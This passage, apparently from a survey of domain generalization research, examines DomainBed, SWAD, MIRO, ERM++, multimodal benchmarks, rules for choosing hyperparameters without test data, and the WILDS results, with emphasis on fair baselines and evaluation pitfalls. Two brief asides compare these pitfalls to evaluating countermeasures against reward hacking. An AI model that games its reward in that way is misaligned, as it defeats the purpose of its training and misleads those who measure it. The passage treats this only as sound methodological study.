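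Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead drew 20 new settings in each repetition, along with new starting weights and new splits of the data. Their standard error is the standard deviation of the three resulting scores divided by √3, so it includes variation from the search. This variation is sometimes large. For example, a feature-matching method called MMD scored 23.4% on DomainNet with a standard error of 9.5 points. Two searches ending near 33% and one near 4% would produce those figures, and running only one of them would not have revealed the problem.

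With only three repetitions, however, the comparison can miss real gains. On Terra Incognita, plain training scored 46.1% with a standard error of 1.8, and CORAL scored 47.6% with a standard error of 1.0. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{1.8^2+1.0^2}\approx 2.1$$

With three scores per method, a difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level in a standard t-test. Here that is nearly six points, and the observed difference is 1.5. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over plain training with the number of trials they ran, but on a dataset this noisy, a method could be several points better without the difference being significant. DomainBed is therefore good evidence against large general gains, but only weak evidence against small ones.

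### Gains that survived the same rules

Some later methods did beat plain training under rules close to DomainBed's. Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, changed what happens to the weights during training and left the loss alone. Their method averages the network's weights over many consecutive steps:

$$\theta_{\text{SWAD}}=\frac{1}{t_e-t_s+1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after step $t$. Averaging starts at step $t_s$, when the loss on held-back images from the training domains stops falling, and ends at $t_e$, when that loss has clearly begun to rise.

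The idea behind averaging weights is that many nearby settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, forming a flat region of the loss. Plain training tends to stop near the edge of that region. When a new domain shifts the loss, a network near the edge may end up on a steep slope, while one near the centre is more likely to stay in the flat region. Cha and colleagues plotted the loss around networks trained on PACS and saw this pattern. They also prove a bound on the error in a new domain that is lower for flat regions, but the bound includes a term for the distance between domains, which averaging does not reduce.

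SWAD averaged 66.9% on the five non-digit datasets, 3.6 points above DomainBed's published figure for plain training. Part of that difference is not due to SWAD's weight averaging. Cha and colleagues found that DomainBed's 5,000 training steps were too few for DomainNet, so they used 15,000 there. When they reran plain training with this change, its average rose from 63.3% to 64.2%. SWAD's gain over that fairer baseline is 2.7 points. The team also searched a smaller range of settings than DomainBed does, to save computation.

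Their experiments on PACS count against one simple explanation of such gains, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's suggestion that whatever improves accuracy on familiar domains also improves it on new ones. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, raised accuracy on the familiar domains from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered it on the hidden domain from 85.3% to 83.8%. SWAD raised accuracy on both.

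Cha, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models*, took another route. Their method, MIRO, assumes that the pretrained network's features already suit many domains, so fine-tuning on a few domains shouldn't change them more than necessary. In the form they used, it adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\lambda\sum_k\left[\log\sigma_k^2+\frac{(z_k^0-z_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}\right]$$

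For a given image, $z_k^0$ is the value of feature *k* in the original pretrained network and $z_k$ is its value in the network being trained. Training also adjusts $\sigma_k^2$, which determines how freely feature *k* can change. A large $\sigma_k^2$ reduces the penalty for changing the feature but increases the logarithm, so most features stay close to their original values and a few change more.

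With ResNet-50, MIRO raised the average from 64.2% to 65.9%. With CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million captioned images, the gain was far larger, from 61.1% with plain training to 73.7% with MIRO. Plain training did worse with CLIP than with ResNet-50, which was pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet dataset. This suggests that fine-tuning damaged useful features in CLIP and that MIRO preserved them. A separate problem is that CLIP's pretraining data may have included images from the test domains.

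SWAD and MIRO use domain labels only to put images from every domain into each training batch. Their success therefore does little to support the theory behind IRM or domain-adversarial training, which rely on the labels to learn from how the domains differ.

### Improving plain training instead

In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) asked how far plain training could go if they tuned the parts that DomainBed had left fixed. They trained until accuracy on held-back images stopped improving, then trained again with those images included. They started from ResNet-50 weights produced by a more recent training recipe, and briefly trained the new final layer before changing the rest of the network. They also averaged the weights during training. The loss was still the ordinary average over pooled examples.

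The result was an average of 68.9% on the five datasets. That is 4.7 points above the rerun baseline of 64.2% and 5.6 points above DomainBed's original 63.3%. Teterwak and colleagues describe the gain as over 5%. They also removed one change at a time to see what each contributed. Removing weight averaging lowered the reported average the most, to 65.9%. The average was 67.6% without the newer starting weights and 67.7% without the second round of training on all the images.

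The older methods did not have ERM++'s starting weights, which complicates the comparison. At 67.6%, ERM++ is ahead of SWAD alone but slightly behind MIRO and SWAD combined, which reached 68.1%. The claim that it beats every earlier method with ResNet-50 therefore depends partly on better starting weights. DomainBed's ResNet-50 had the same kind of advantage over papers that used ResNet-18.

A more useful comparison adds the same method to both a weaker and a stronger version of plain training. Teterwak and colleagues did this for MIRO and for DiWA, which averages the weights of networks from many separate training runs. Cha and colleagues had already done this for CORAL, using SWAD as the stronger version.

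| Added method | Gain over weaker plain training | Gain over stronger plain training |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 1.2 points (63.3% to 64.5%) | 0.4 points (66.9% to 67.3%) |
| MIRO | 1.7 points (64.2% to 65.9%) | 0.5 points (68.9% to 69.4%) |
| DiWA | 3.8 points (64.2% to 68.0%) | 0.4 points (68.9% to 69.3%) |

All three gains shrink by more than half. The original gains can still be real. For example, DiWA and ERM++ both average weights, so it isn't surprising that combining them adds little. CORAL's 0.4 points may also be an underestimate, since Cha and colleagues used its default settings with SWAD without searching for better ones. But someone who saw only the middle column would greatly overestimate how much these methods add to a well-tuned system. Similarly, a large fall in hack rate from a reward-hacking countermeasure is hard to interpret without knowing how well the researchers tuned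 the ordinary training they compared it with.

What counts as plain training has also changed. Weight averaging was a new method in 2021 and part of plain training in 2023. The claim that nothing beats plain training therefore changes meaning over time, because people keep adding whatever works to it.

### The same test with several kinds of input

Multimodal domain generalization uses more than one kind of input, such as the picture, sound and motion in a video. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) present MMDG-Bench, a comparison modelled on DomainBed. They trained 7,402 networks to compare plain training with eight specialized methods on 95 cross-domain tasks. The tasks come from six datasets and involve recognizing actions in video, diagnosing faults in motors, and judging the sentiment of what people say. They conclude that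 the specialized methods offer only marginal gains over plain training.

Their results are more favourable to the methods than that. On sentiment, the best method scored only slightly higher than plain training, at 66.6% against 65.6%. On EPIC-Kitchens, a set of kitchen videos in which each of three kitchens is a domain, the best method using picture, sound and motion scored 68.1%, against 63.0% for plain training. On motor faults, the best method scored 78.2% and plain training 69.9%. The ranking of the methods changed a great deal between tasks. MBCD was the best on EPIC-Kitchens with picture and sound, but it came last on motor faults, just below plain training.

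Picking the winner on each dataset after seeing the test scores overstates the accuracy a user could expect. But one method, MOOSA, also beat plain training on average accuracy in every comparison that used several training domains, by between 1.0 and 8.3 points. MOOSA, of which Dong is also the first author, gives the network extra tasks during training, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another. Dong and colleagues searched for settings less thoroughly than DomainBed did. They tried the default settings and ten random ones, then retrained the best with two more random seeds. Since they did not repeat the search, a lucky choice of settings would affect all three runs.

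*MMDG-Bench* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark of the same name, helps show where such gains come from by separating the techniques for combining several inputs from those for handling new domains. On EPIC-Kitchens, simply pooling the training domains scored 62.0%. Adding four techniques for combining picture, sound and motion raised this to 66.3%, still with plain training. Adding the best of four domain generalization methods raised it to 67.0%. On a second dataset, whose domains are humans, animals and cartoons, the three scores were 65.5%, 71.8% and 72.1%.

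Most of the improvement therefore came from better use of the inputs, which would probably help on familiar domains too. The same may be true of MOOSA's lead, because the plain training in Dong and colleagues' comparison had no techniques for using the inputs better. But when Zhan and colleagues switched to larger transformer networks on EPIC-Kitchens, the best domain generalization methods improved on plain training by 2.7 points.

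## Choosing hyperparameters without the test domain

After DomainBed trains a method with 20 random combinations of settings, the researcher has to pick one of the resulting networks. This is easy in ordinary supervised learning, where the validation set can come from the same source as the test data. Domain generalization has no such validation set, because the test domain has to stay unknown until the end. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that some earlier papers chose networks using rules that nobody had studied well, and that others didn't say how they chose their settings, which leaves readers unable to tell whether the researchers looked at the test data.

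Hyperparameter choice can determine whether a method has any effect. When λ, the weight of IRM's penalty, is near zero, IRM is the same as plain training, so tuning λ also means choosing between the two.

### Three selection rules

DomainBed's usual rule is training-domain validation, which pools the images held back from each training domain and keeps the network with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that test examples are similar enough to training examples that the same network will do well on both. The assumption is weakest when the domains are very different.

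Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation imitates the real test. For each combination of settings, a researcher with three training hospitals trains a network on two and tests it on the third, repeating this until each hospital has been held out once. The average of the three accuracies is the score for that combination. After scoring all 20 combinations, the researcher uses the best one to train a final network on all three hospitals. The assumption is that the training hospitals and the future one are like random draws from a single population. The rule needs many more training runs, and each trial network learns from one domain fewer than the final network.

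In oracle selection, the researcher scores each network on a sample of the test domain and keeps the best. With unlimited access one could train on the test domain, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow only 20 queries per method, one for each combination of settings. This rules out early stopping, which would require scoring many checkpoints from the same training run, so they train every network for the same number of steps and consider only the last checkpoint.

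*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) does not regard oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark methods. Its scores can be too high, because it uses test data, or too low, because the limit on test queries restricts the choice of hyperparameters. On Office-Home, for example, plain training scored 67.1% with oracle selection and 67.5% with training-domain validation, although that difference is within the error bars. The paper also mentions limiting access by adding random noise to each accuracy before the researcher sees it, an idea borrowed from differential privacy. *WOODS* (2022), a benchmark for time series, defines a compromise that uses validation data from the training domains and also queries the test domain once per training run.

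### IRM on Colored MNIST

The three rules lead to three different conclusions about IRM on Colored MNIST in the first version of the DomainBed results. In this dataset, colour predicts the label well in two domains and is usually wrong in the third. Each column below shows a test on one hidden domain, named by how often colour matches the label there.

| Selection rule | Method | Hidden: 90% | Hidden: 80% | Hidden: 10% | Average |
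|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Plain training | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| Training-domain validation | IRM | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Plain training | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 34.2% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | IRM | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 36.3% |
| Oracle selection | Plain training | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
| Oracle selection | IRM | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

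On average, IRM scores 0.2 points below plain training under the first rule, 2.1 points above it under the second and 11.7 points above it under the third. Comparing IRM's oracle score with plain training's ordinary score would show a gain of 18.2 points, which is why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn against comparing scores obtained under different rules.

Of the three tests, only the one that hides the domain where colour is right 10% of the time is hard, because colour then predicts the label better than shape does in both training domains. When the 90% domain is hidden instead, colour is right 80% of the time in one training domain and 10% in the other. Over the pooled images it is right 45% of the time, which makes it nearly useless, so plain training learns shape and gets close to the 75% accuracy that shape allows. The same happens when the 80% domain is hidden.

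For that test, training-domain validation selects the wrong networks. A network that classifies by colour scores about 85% on the pooled validation images, compared with about 75% for one that classifies by shape. Even if the search produces an IRM network that has learned shape, the rule will rank almost any colour-based network above it. Both methods therefore score 10% on the test, the same as colour alone would give.

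With leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, both methods drop to just under 50% on the two easy tests, probably because leaving out one of the two training domains leaves only one to train on. When the 90% domain is hidden, a network trained only on the 80% domain follows colour and is right on 10% of the images in the 10% domain. A network trained only on the 10% domain learns the reverse colour rule and is right on 20% of the images in the 80% domain. Settings that train well therefore get a cross-validation score of about 15%. Settings that train so badly that the network gives every image the same label get about 50%, so cross-validation selects them. IRM's penalty is also tuned without a second training domain to compare with the first, so it can't serve its purpose. IRM gains 2.1 points here, but neither method does better than guessing.

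Under oracle selection, nearly all of IRM's advantage comes from the 10% domain, where it leads by 35.2 points. Divided across the three domains, that lead accounts for the 11.7-point gain in the average. IRM's 65.2% is also close to its score in the original experiment, which also used test data to choose the settings. IRM can clearly produce a network that relies on shape, but recognizing that network without the test domain remains an open problem.

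### How one dataset moves an average

Colored MNIST is one of DomainBed's seven datasets, so a gain of 11.7 points there adds 1.7 points to a method's overall average, which is more than most methods gain or lose on everything else. With oracle selection, IRM averages 69.2% over the seven datasets and plain training averages 68.9%. Without Colored MNIST, IRM's average is about 1.8 points lower than plain training's. Its largest loss is on DomainNet, where it scores 36.0% and plain training scores 41.6%. IRM's slightly higher overall average can therefore mislead readers, because it comes from a large gain on one artificial dataset that outweighs somewhat worse results on the rest.

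*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021), a later benchmark, has the same problem. It compares 16 methods, including plain training, on three datasets in which a misleading cue changes its relation to the label. The researchers used oracle selection for Colored MNIST and for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and separate validation domains for NICO, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles. IRM averaged 73.0% and plain training 63.1%, but IRM's lead came entirely from Colored MNIST, where the scores were 60.2% and 29.9%. On the two photographic datasets, plain training averaged 0.3 points higher. On CelebA, IRM scored 85.4% and plain training 87.2%. Poor selection can't explain IRM's lower score there, since the researchers chose its settings using test data.

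### Validation on other domains

In DomainBed, leave-one-domain-out validation gave a lower average accuracy than training-domain validation for all nine methods. For plain training, the average fell from 67.0% to 63.8%. Leave-one-domain-out still seems closer to the real problem, because it tests a network on a domain it has not seen.

Koh and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion with *WILDS*. They set aside whole domains for validation, separate from the training and test domains. In the wildlife dataset, for instance, they trained on photographs from 243 cameras, chose settings on 32 others and tested on another 48. On six datasets, using plain training throughout, they compared validation on separate domains with validation on new examples from the training domains. Using separate domains improved test-domain results on three datasets, by 0.9 to 4.5 points on each dataset's own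 measure, and left them unchanged on the other three.

They suggest that the results disagree because *WILDS* tends to have many more domains, DomainBed's domains can be as different from one another as cartoons and photographs, and the two teams followed different procedures.

The number of domains alone does not explain much. The largest improvement in *WILDS*, from 65.8% to 70.3%, was on the tumour images, which come from only five hospitals. There was no improvement on product reviews from 2,586 users or on code from 8,421 repositories. The 4.5-point improvement on tumour images could be chance, because Koh and colleagues averaged ten training runs with standard deviations of 4.9 and 6.4 points. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the benefit grows with the number of domains. With thousands of users in training, new examples from those users may already be varied enough to choose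 settings well.

The procedure matters more, at least for Colored MNIST. Koh and colleagues train on the same domains whichever validation set they use. DomainBed's leave-one-domain-out cross-validation scores each combination of settings with networks trained without one of the training domains, and Colored MNIST is the only dataset where that leaves a single domain. Most of the loss from switching to this procedure comes from Colored MNIST. Plain training loses 3.2 points over all seven datasets, but only about 0.8 when Colored MNIST is excluded. All nine methods still do worse on the remaining six datasets, by 0.2 points for CORAL and up to 2.5 for a variant of domain-adversarial training.

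That leaves the question of how similar the domains are. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) come close to testing this directly. They compared training-domain validation with validation on a separate domain, using hospital data. They measured how reliably a model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who doesn't, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With chest X-rays from four sources, two for training, one for validation and one for testing, the separate validation source didn't help. Plain training scored 0.862 with training-domain validation and 0.845 with the separate source.

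They then used intensive-care records from several regions of the United States to predict whether patients would die in hospital, and added a misleading cue. The cue was a copy of the correct answer, which they reversed for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions, 50% in the validation group and 90% in the test region. Plain training scored 0.305 with training-domain validation and 0.678 with the separate validation group. When they made the copy less reliable in training, reversing 30% on average, the two scores were almost the same, at 0.694 and 0.697.

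The number of domains was the same in each version of the intensive-care experiment, so it can't be the cause. The versions differed in whether the validation group departed from the training regions in the same way as the test region. The added cue was worthless in the validation group, so the rule favoured models that used it less. Zhang and colleagues say this result is to be expected, because they deliberately placed the validation group between training and test. A real hospital has no guarantee that its validation domain will fall there, and one that differs in some other way may be no more useful than extra training-domain data, as with the X-rays.

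The rule for choosing hyperparameters also mattered more than the method in this experiment. Using IRM instead of plain training raised the score by 0.04 under one rule and 0.06 under the other, while changing the rule raised the score of plain training by 0.37. Even then, plain training scored well below the about 0.87 it reached without the added cue.

On the tumour images, choosing hyperparameters on other domains lowered accuracy at the training hospitals from 98.7% to 93.2%, which matters if the model will be used there too. The survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) points out that the result can also depend heavily on which domain is used for validation. Averaging over every left-out domain reduces that dependence but doesn't make the search stable. In DomainBed, plain training scored 99.0% on digits rotated by 15 degrees. Domain-adversarial training with leave-one-domain-out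 validation scored 78.1%, with a standard error of 16.5 points, so at least one of the three hyperparameter searches must have chosen very bad settings.

### Methods without a selection rule

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalization method is incomplete until it includes a way to choose its settings. They consider this choice a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the network, and one that needs its own assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. Finding good assumptions of this kind is the purpose of domain generalization research, so a method that leaves them to the user omits a central part of the problem. For example, a hospital that wants to use IRM has to set λ before it has any results from the new site. The 65.2% does not help if the hospital cannot tell which network will achieve it. A countermeasure against reward hacking is incomplete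 in the same way if its developers set its strength using the hack rate on the exploit family reserved for the final test.

The argument is convincing as a standard for claims about practical use, but less so as a reason to ignore oracle results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves allow that incomplete methods can be useful steps in research. Oracle results show whether any of the 20 networks does well on the test domain, and a better selection rule can help only if one does. On the reversed-colour test, the best IRM networks scored about 65% and the best networks from plain training about 30%, so IRM had produced better networks that an improved rule might select.

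Li and colleagues show that choosing hyperparameters without test data can still achieve part of the possible gain in accuracy. Their full method pairs images in both the training and validation data so that colour no longer predicts the label. They also tried rebalancing only the validation images. On the rebalanced set, a network that follows colour scores about 50%, and one that follows shape scores about 75%. Choosing hyperparameters on this set raised average accuracy on Colored MNIST from 52.0% to 61.4% for IRM and from 51.5% to 58.2% for plain training.

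Selecting hyperparameters on the rebalanced set improved plain training as much as oracle selection had in DomainBed. For IRM it recovered about half of the oracle gain, and IRM led plain training by 3.2 points. That is probably the fairest available estimate for this dataset, since both methods used a sensible selection rule and neither used test data. But rebalancing assumes that anything that still distinguishes the training domains once the label is known is misleading, which is true of Colored MNIST by construction.

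Oracle results also tend to favour methods whose accuracy varies a lot between settings. Suppose two methods both average 60% on the test domain over random settings, with standard deviations of 2 and 5 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 settings is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, or 63.7% for the first method and 69.3% for the second. A user who had to choose without test data, and whose rule was no better than picking at random, would average 60% with either. A large oracle gain therefore shows that good settings exist, but gives little idea of how hard they are to find. IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST probably varies widely, because its penalty can be too weak to matter or strong enough to suppress colour.

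Better selection can often add only a little accuracy on ordinary photographs and drawings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe the gain of about two points from oracle selection as possible room for improvement. For plain training, the gain averages 1.9 points over seven datasets and about 1.2 without Colored MNIST. Most of that 1.2 comes from Terra Incognita, where accuracy rises from 47.2% to 52.7%. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the same gain on DomainNet and on NICO++, a larger set of photographs with six kinds of surroundings. They trained on three domains and tested on the other three, then swapped the two groups. Using each test domain's own data to choose its settings raised accuracy by 0.07 and 0.82 points on DomainNet and by 0.49 and 1.26 points on NICO++.

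A one-point advantage is still enough to change the ranking, because most methods are within a point of each other. Yu and colleagues found that the advantage shrinks when the same hyperparameters have to be used for several test domains. With three test domains, it fell from 1.26 points to 0.72 in one case and from 0.49 to 0.10 in the other. Using one set of hyperparameters for several unseen domains is also closer to real use than DomainBed's practice of choosing new ones for each hidden domain.

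Their other concern is that test results can influence the search range, even when researchers never use oracle selection. DomainBed's software chooses among the 20 combinations without test data, but the researcher decides beforehand which range of settings to search. Someone who has already seen which penalty weights work on PACS or Office-Home can narrow the range to those weights, perhaps only to save computation. The final selection would still follow the rules. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing on a domain that nobody had used when they fixed the search range.

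## WILDS: test domains taken from real deployments

Most of DomainBed's domains are convenient rather than realistic. Few people need a classifier trained on paintings and cartoons to work on sketches, and a method's results on such data may not predict whether it would help a hospital. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset consistently made them less robust on satellite images. They built *WILDS* from data where training and test differ in ways that the model's users would encounter.

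### Choosing the ten datasets

Koh and colleagues chose the datasets with specialists in each field and set three conditions. Models trained with standard methods had to do much worse on the test domains than on familiar ones. The data split and the score had to match a real use. The training data had to come from several labelled domains, since a method can't learn how domains differ if it sees only one.

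| Dataset | Task | Test domains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photograph | New cameras | Macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour in tissue | A new hospital | Accuracy |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment that cells received | New experimental batches | Accuracy |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict a molecule's biological activity | New molecular structures | Average precision |
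| GlobalWheat | Find heads of wheat in a field | Fields on other continents | Detection accuracy |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Demographic groups, all present in training | Accuracy on the worst group |
| FMoW | Classify land use from satellite images | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | New countries | Correlation, urban or rural, whichever is lower |
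| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | New reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
| Py150 | Complete Python code | New code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names |

The measured drop depends on which parts of the code are scored. Programmers mostly use code completion for class and method names, so Koh and colleagues count only those. For these names, accuracy falls from 75.4% in familiar repositories to 67.9% in new ones. Over all the code, it falls less, from 74.5% to 69.6%, because punctuation and keywords are much the same everywhere.

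Every dataset comes with an official split, so all researchers train and test on the same domains. DomainBed hides each domain in turn, but most *WILDS* datasets have one fixed test set, and the result can depend heavily on its contents. For the tumour images, Koh and colleagues deliberately tested on the hospital whose images looked most distinctive. Plain training scored 70.3% there and 84.9% at the hospital they used for validation. Part of that gap comes from picking the models that did best at the validation hospital, but 70.3% is probably still a pessimistic estimate for a typical new hospital.

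### From camera to score

Ecologists leave cameras in the wild that take a burst of photographs when something moves. They want a model to identify the species in each photograph, including photographs from cameras they install later. Each camera has its own background, lighting and mix of species, so a model may learn to associate a species with a particular clump of trees. The iWildCam dataset has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras, with 182 possible labels, including "empty". About a third of the photographs contain no animal.

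Koh and colleagues randomly assigned whole cameras to the training, validation and test sets, which gave them 129,809 training photographs and 42,791 test photographs. They also set aside 8,154 photographs that the training cameras took on other days, to measure performance on cameras seen in training. They kept all the photographs from one burst in the same set, since otherwise the test would include near-copies of training images.

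The score gives rare species the same weight as common ones, because endangered animals are rare and matter most to conservation. For each species, it combines precision *P*, the share of photographs given that label that really show the species, with recall *R*, the share of the species' photographs that the model finds:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 is the average F1 score across all species in the test set, here on a scale from 0 to 100. With plain training, a ResNet-50 scored 47.0 on familiar cameras and 31.0 on new ones. Its accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. The model probably still recognized empty frames and common animals, with the largest drops in performance on the species that ecologists find hardest to count.

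Even 48 test cameras are a small sample. The same models had a higher macro F1 (37.4) but lower accuracy (62.7%) on the 32 validation cameras, which came from the same random draw. Koh and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the animals and the number of empty frames that each group of cameras happened to record.

### Measuring the harm done by a shift

The scores of 47.0 and 31.0 come from different sets of photographs, and one set may be harder. Koh and colleagues accept that risk for the camera photographs because they divided the cameras at random. The comparison needs more care for the wheat images, because all the training images come from Europe and all the test images come from North America and Australia.

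The score for wheat is the number of heads the model finds, divided by the total of heads found, heads missed and false detections. Plain training scored 77.1% on new images from the European fields and 51.2% on the other continents. To find out how much of this was due to unfamiliarity, Koh and colleagues moved half of the images from each test session into the training set. They removed the same number of European images, so the training set stayed the same size. Then they tested the old and new models on the remaining half. The model trained only on Europe scored 49.6%, and the model trained on the mixture scored 63.3%. The full drop can therefore be split in two:

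$$77.1-49.6=(77.1-63.3)+(63.3-49.6)=13.8+13.7$$

The 13.7 points measure the harm from the shift, because both scores come from the same images and only the training data changed. The other 13.8 points remain after the model has trained on images from the new regions, so they mostly reflect harder images. This split is approximate because only about a quarter of the mixed training set came from the new regions, and the model also had to handle Europe. More images from the new regions might have raised its score above 63.3%, so the harm is more likely to be above 13.7 points than below.

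The harm also varied widely between fields. In a Canadian session, the model trained on European images scored 77.1%, and adding images from the new regions raised this only to 78.3%. In one session at Maricopa in the United States, the same change raised the score from 17.9% to 48.9%. The score there was still low because the photographs have strong contrast and leaves hide some of the wheat.

Koh and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on other datasets. In this table, the simple gap is the first score minus the third, and the better gap is the second minus the third.

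| Dataset | Old domains | New domains, trained on a mixture | New domains, trained on old ones | Simple gap | Better gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 77.1% | 63.3% | 49.6% | 27.5 | 13.7 |
| Satellite images, worst region | 58.3% | 48.6% | 32.3% | 26.0 | 16.3 |
| Tumour images | 93.2% | 82.9% | 71.0% | 22.2 | 11.9 |
| Treated cells | 35.9% | 39.8% | 29.9% | 6.0 | 9.9 |

The simple gap can understate the harm from a domain shift as well as overstate it. For the treated cells, the new batches contained slightly more of the cell type that models handle best, which hid part of the harm. For the tumour images, the researchers added one of the new hospital's ten slides to the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose by 11.9 points, and it might have risen further with more slides.

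The satellite images show how shifts in time and region can combine. The model was trained on images from before 2013. On other images from that period, its accuracy was 69.1% in Africa, one of its two best regions. On images from 2016 onwards, its accuracy in Africa was 32.3%, by far the lowest of any region, while the average over all images fell only from 59.7% to 53.0%. Checking only the regions on old images, or only the average on new ones, would have missed most of the drop in Africa.

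For two of the ten datasets, Koh and colleagues instead report the gap between average accuracy and accuracy on the hardest cases. In one dataset, these are the worst group of comments. In the other, they compare average accuracy with accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile (71.9% against 53.8%). The gap between reviewers was similar whether or not the reviewers had appeared in training, so unfamiliarity is not the cause. Chance also contributes to such gaps. In a separate Yelp dataset with 25 reviews per person, average accuracy was 71.5%, and chance alone would have put the 10th-percentile reviewer at about 60% even if every reviewer had been equally easy to predict.

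### Plain training against CORAL, IRM and Group DRO

Koh and colleagues then tested whether three existing methods could reduce the harm. CORAL matches feature distributions between domains, IRM looks for features that support the same classifier in every domain, and Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst domain. The table gives scores on the official test sets, and the PovertyMap scores are correlations.

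| Dataset | Plain training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 | not tested | not tested | 47.9 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
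| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Plain training came first on eight of the ten datasets. Some of the margins are tiny, but on the molecule dataset it scored 27.2 and the next best method scored 22.4. CORAL's lead of 1.8 points on iWildCam is weak evidence of a real gain, because it rests on three training runs per method and CORAL was slightly behind on the validation cameras, at 37.0 against 37.4.

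The tumour image results show the risk of relying too much on a single test domain. At the validation hospital, all three methods scored 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than plain training. At the test hospital, all three scored lower than plain training, CORAL by almost 11 points. Results there also varied widely between training runs.

On the molecule dataset, CORAL and IRM did poorly even on their own training data, scoring 20.0 and 15.9, while plain training reached 36.1. Their penalties kept the models from learning the task. Each domain in this dataset is a scaffold, a cluster of molecules with a similar structure. The training set has 44,930 scaffolds with an average of fewer than eight molecules each, which is too few to give much information about the distribution of features within a scaffold. Koh and colleagues suspect a related problem on iWildCam, where the usual estimate of IRM's penalty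 can be biased when a camera has few photographs.

A method can also shrink the gap between old and new domains without improving accuracy on the new ones. On code completion, plain training's accuracy fell 7.5 points, from 75.4% on familiar repositories to 67.9% on new ones. IRM's fell only 3.0 points, from 67.3% to 64.3%, but it was less accurate than plain training on both. Koh and colleagues therefore ask developers to report accuracy on both familiar and new domains.

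The methods were tuned less evenly than in DomainBed. Koh and colleagues mostly chose settings such as the learning rate for plain training, then reused them for the other methods. For CORAL and IRM they also searched over the weight of the penalty, but tried only three values for one and four for the other. On the tumour, satellite and molecule datasets, the smallest weight they tried performed best in the search for both methods, so even smaller weights might have done better.

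The large losses may therefore be partly due to the narrow search. For GOOD's *Leaderboard*, which covers a separate benchmark for graph data, researchers searched more settings and averaged ten runs. In one test on new molecular scaffolds, CORAL scored 70.7, IRM 70.2, plain training 69.6 and Group DRO 68.2, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points. The dataset is different, so this doesn't overturn the *WILDS* result for molecules, but it suggests that a well-tuned penalty tends to have little effect. *WILDS* is stronger evidence that the methods bring no general gain than that they are harmful.

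### Why the methods helped with toxic comments

CivilComments is the only dataset where all three methods clearly beat plain training. Its score is the lowest accuracy across 16 groups, one for each combination of eight demographic identities a comment may mention and a toxic or non-toxic label. Every group occurs in training, so the difficulty is that certain examples are scarce, and a method can correct for this by giving them more weight.

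Toxic comments are a minority in the training data, and models given plain training were less accurate on them. Koh and colleagues tried the simplest correction, showing the model toxic and non-toxic comments equally often. They also divided the comments into four groups by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions Black identity. CORAL, IRM and Group DRO used these groups as their domains.

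| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Toxic and non-toxic equally often | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Four groups equally often | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| Four groups equally often, with CORAL | 88.7% | 65.6% |
| Four groups equally often, with IRM | 88.8% | 66.3% |
| Group DRO on the four groups | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Balancing toxic and non-toxic comments raised the worst-group score by 13.2 points without using identity information. Group DRO raised it by 14.0 points. The 0.8-point difference is small compared with the variation between Group DRO runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

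The gains from CORAL and IRM come from the sampling. In this implementation, both draw equally from each group, and equal sampling alone scores 66.2%. Adding CORAL's penalty lowers the score by 0.6 points, and adding IRM's raises it by 0.1. Koh and colleagues draw the same conclusion. The evidence that Group DRO itself helps is stronger, since it scored 3.8 points more than equal sampling over the same four groups, but those groups were a poor basis for equal sampling.

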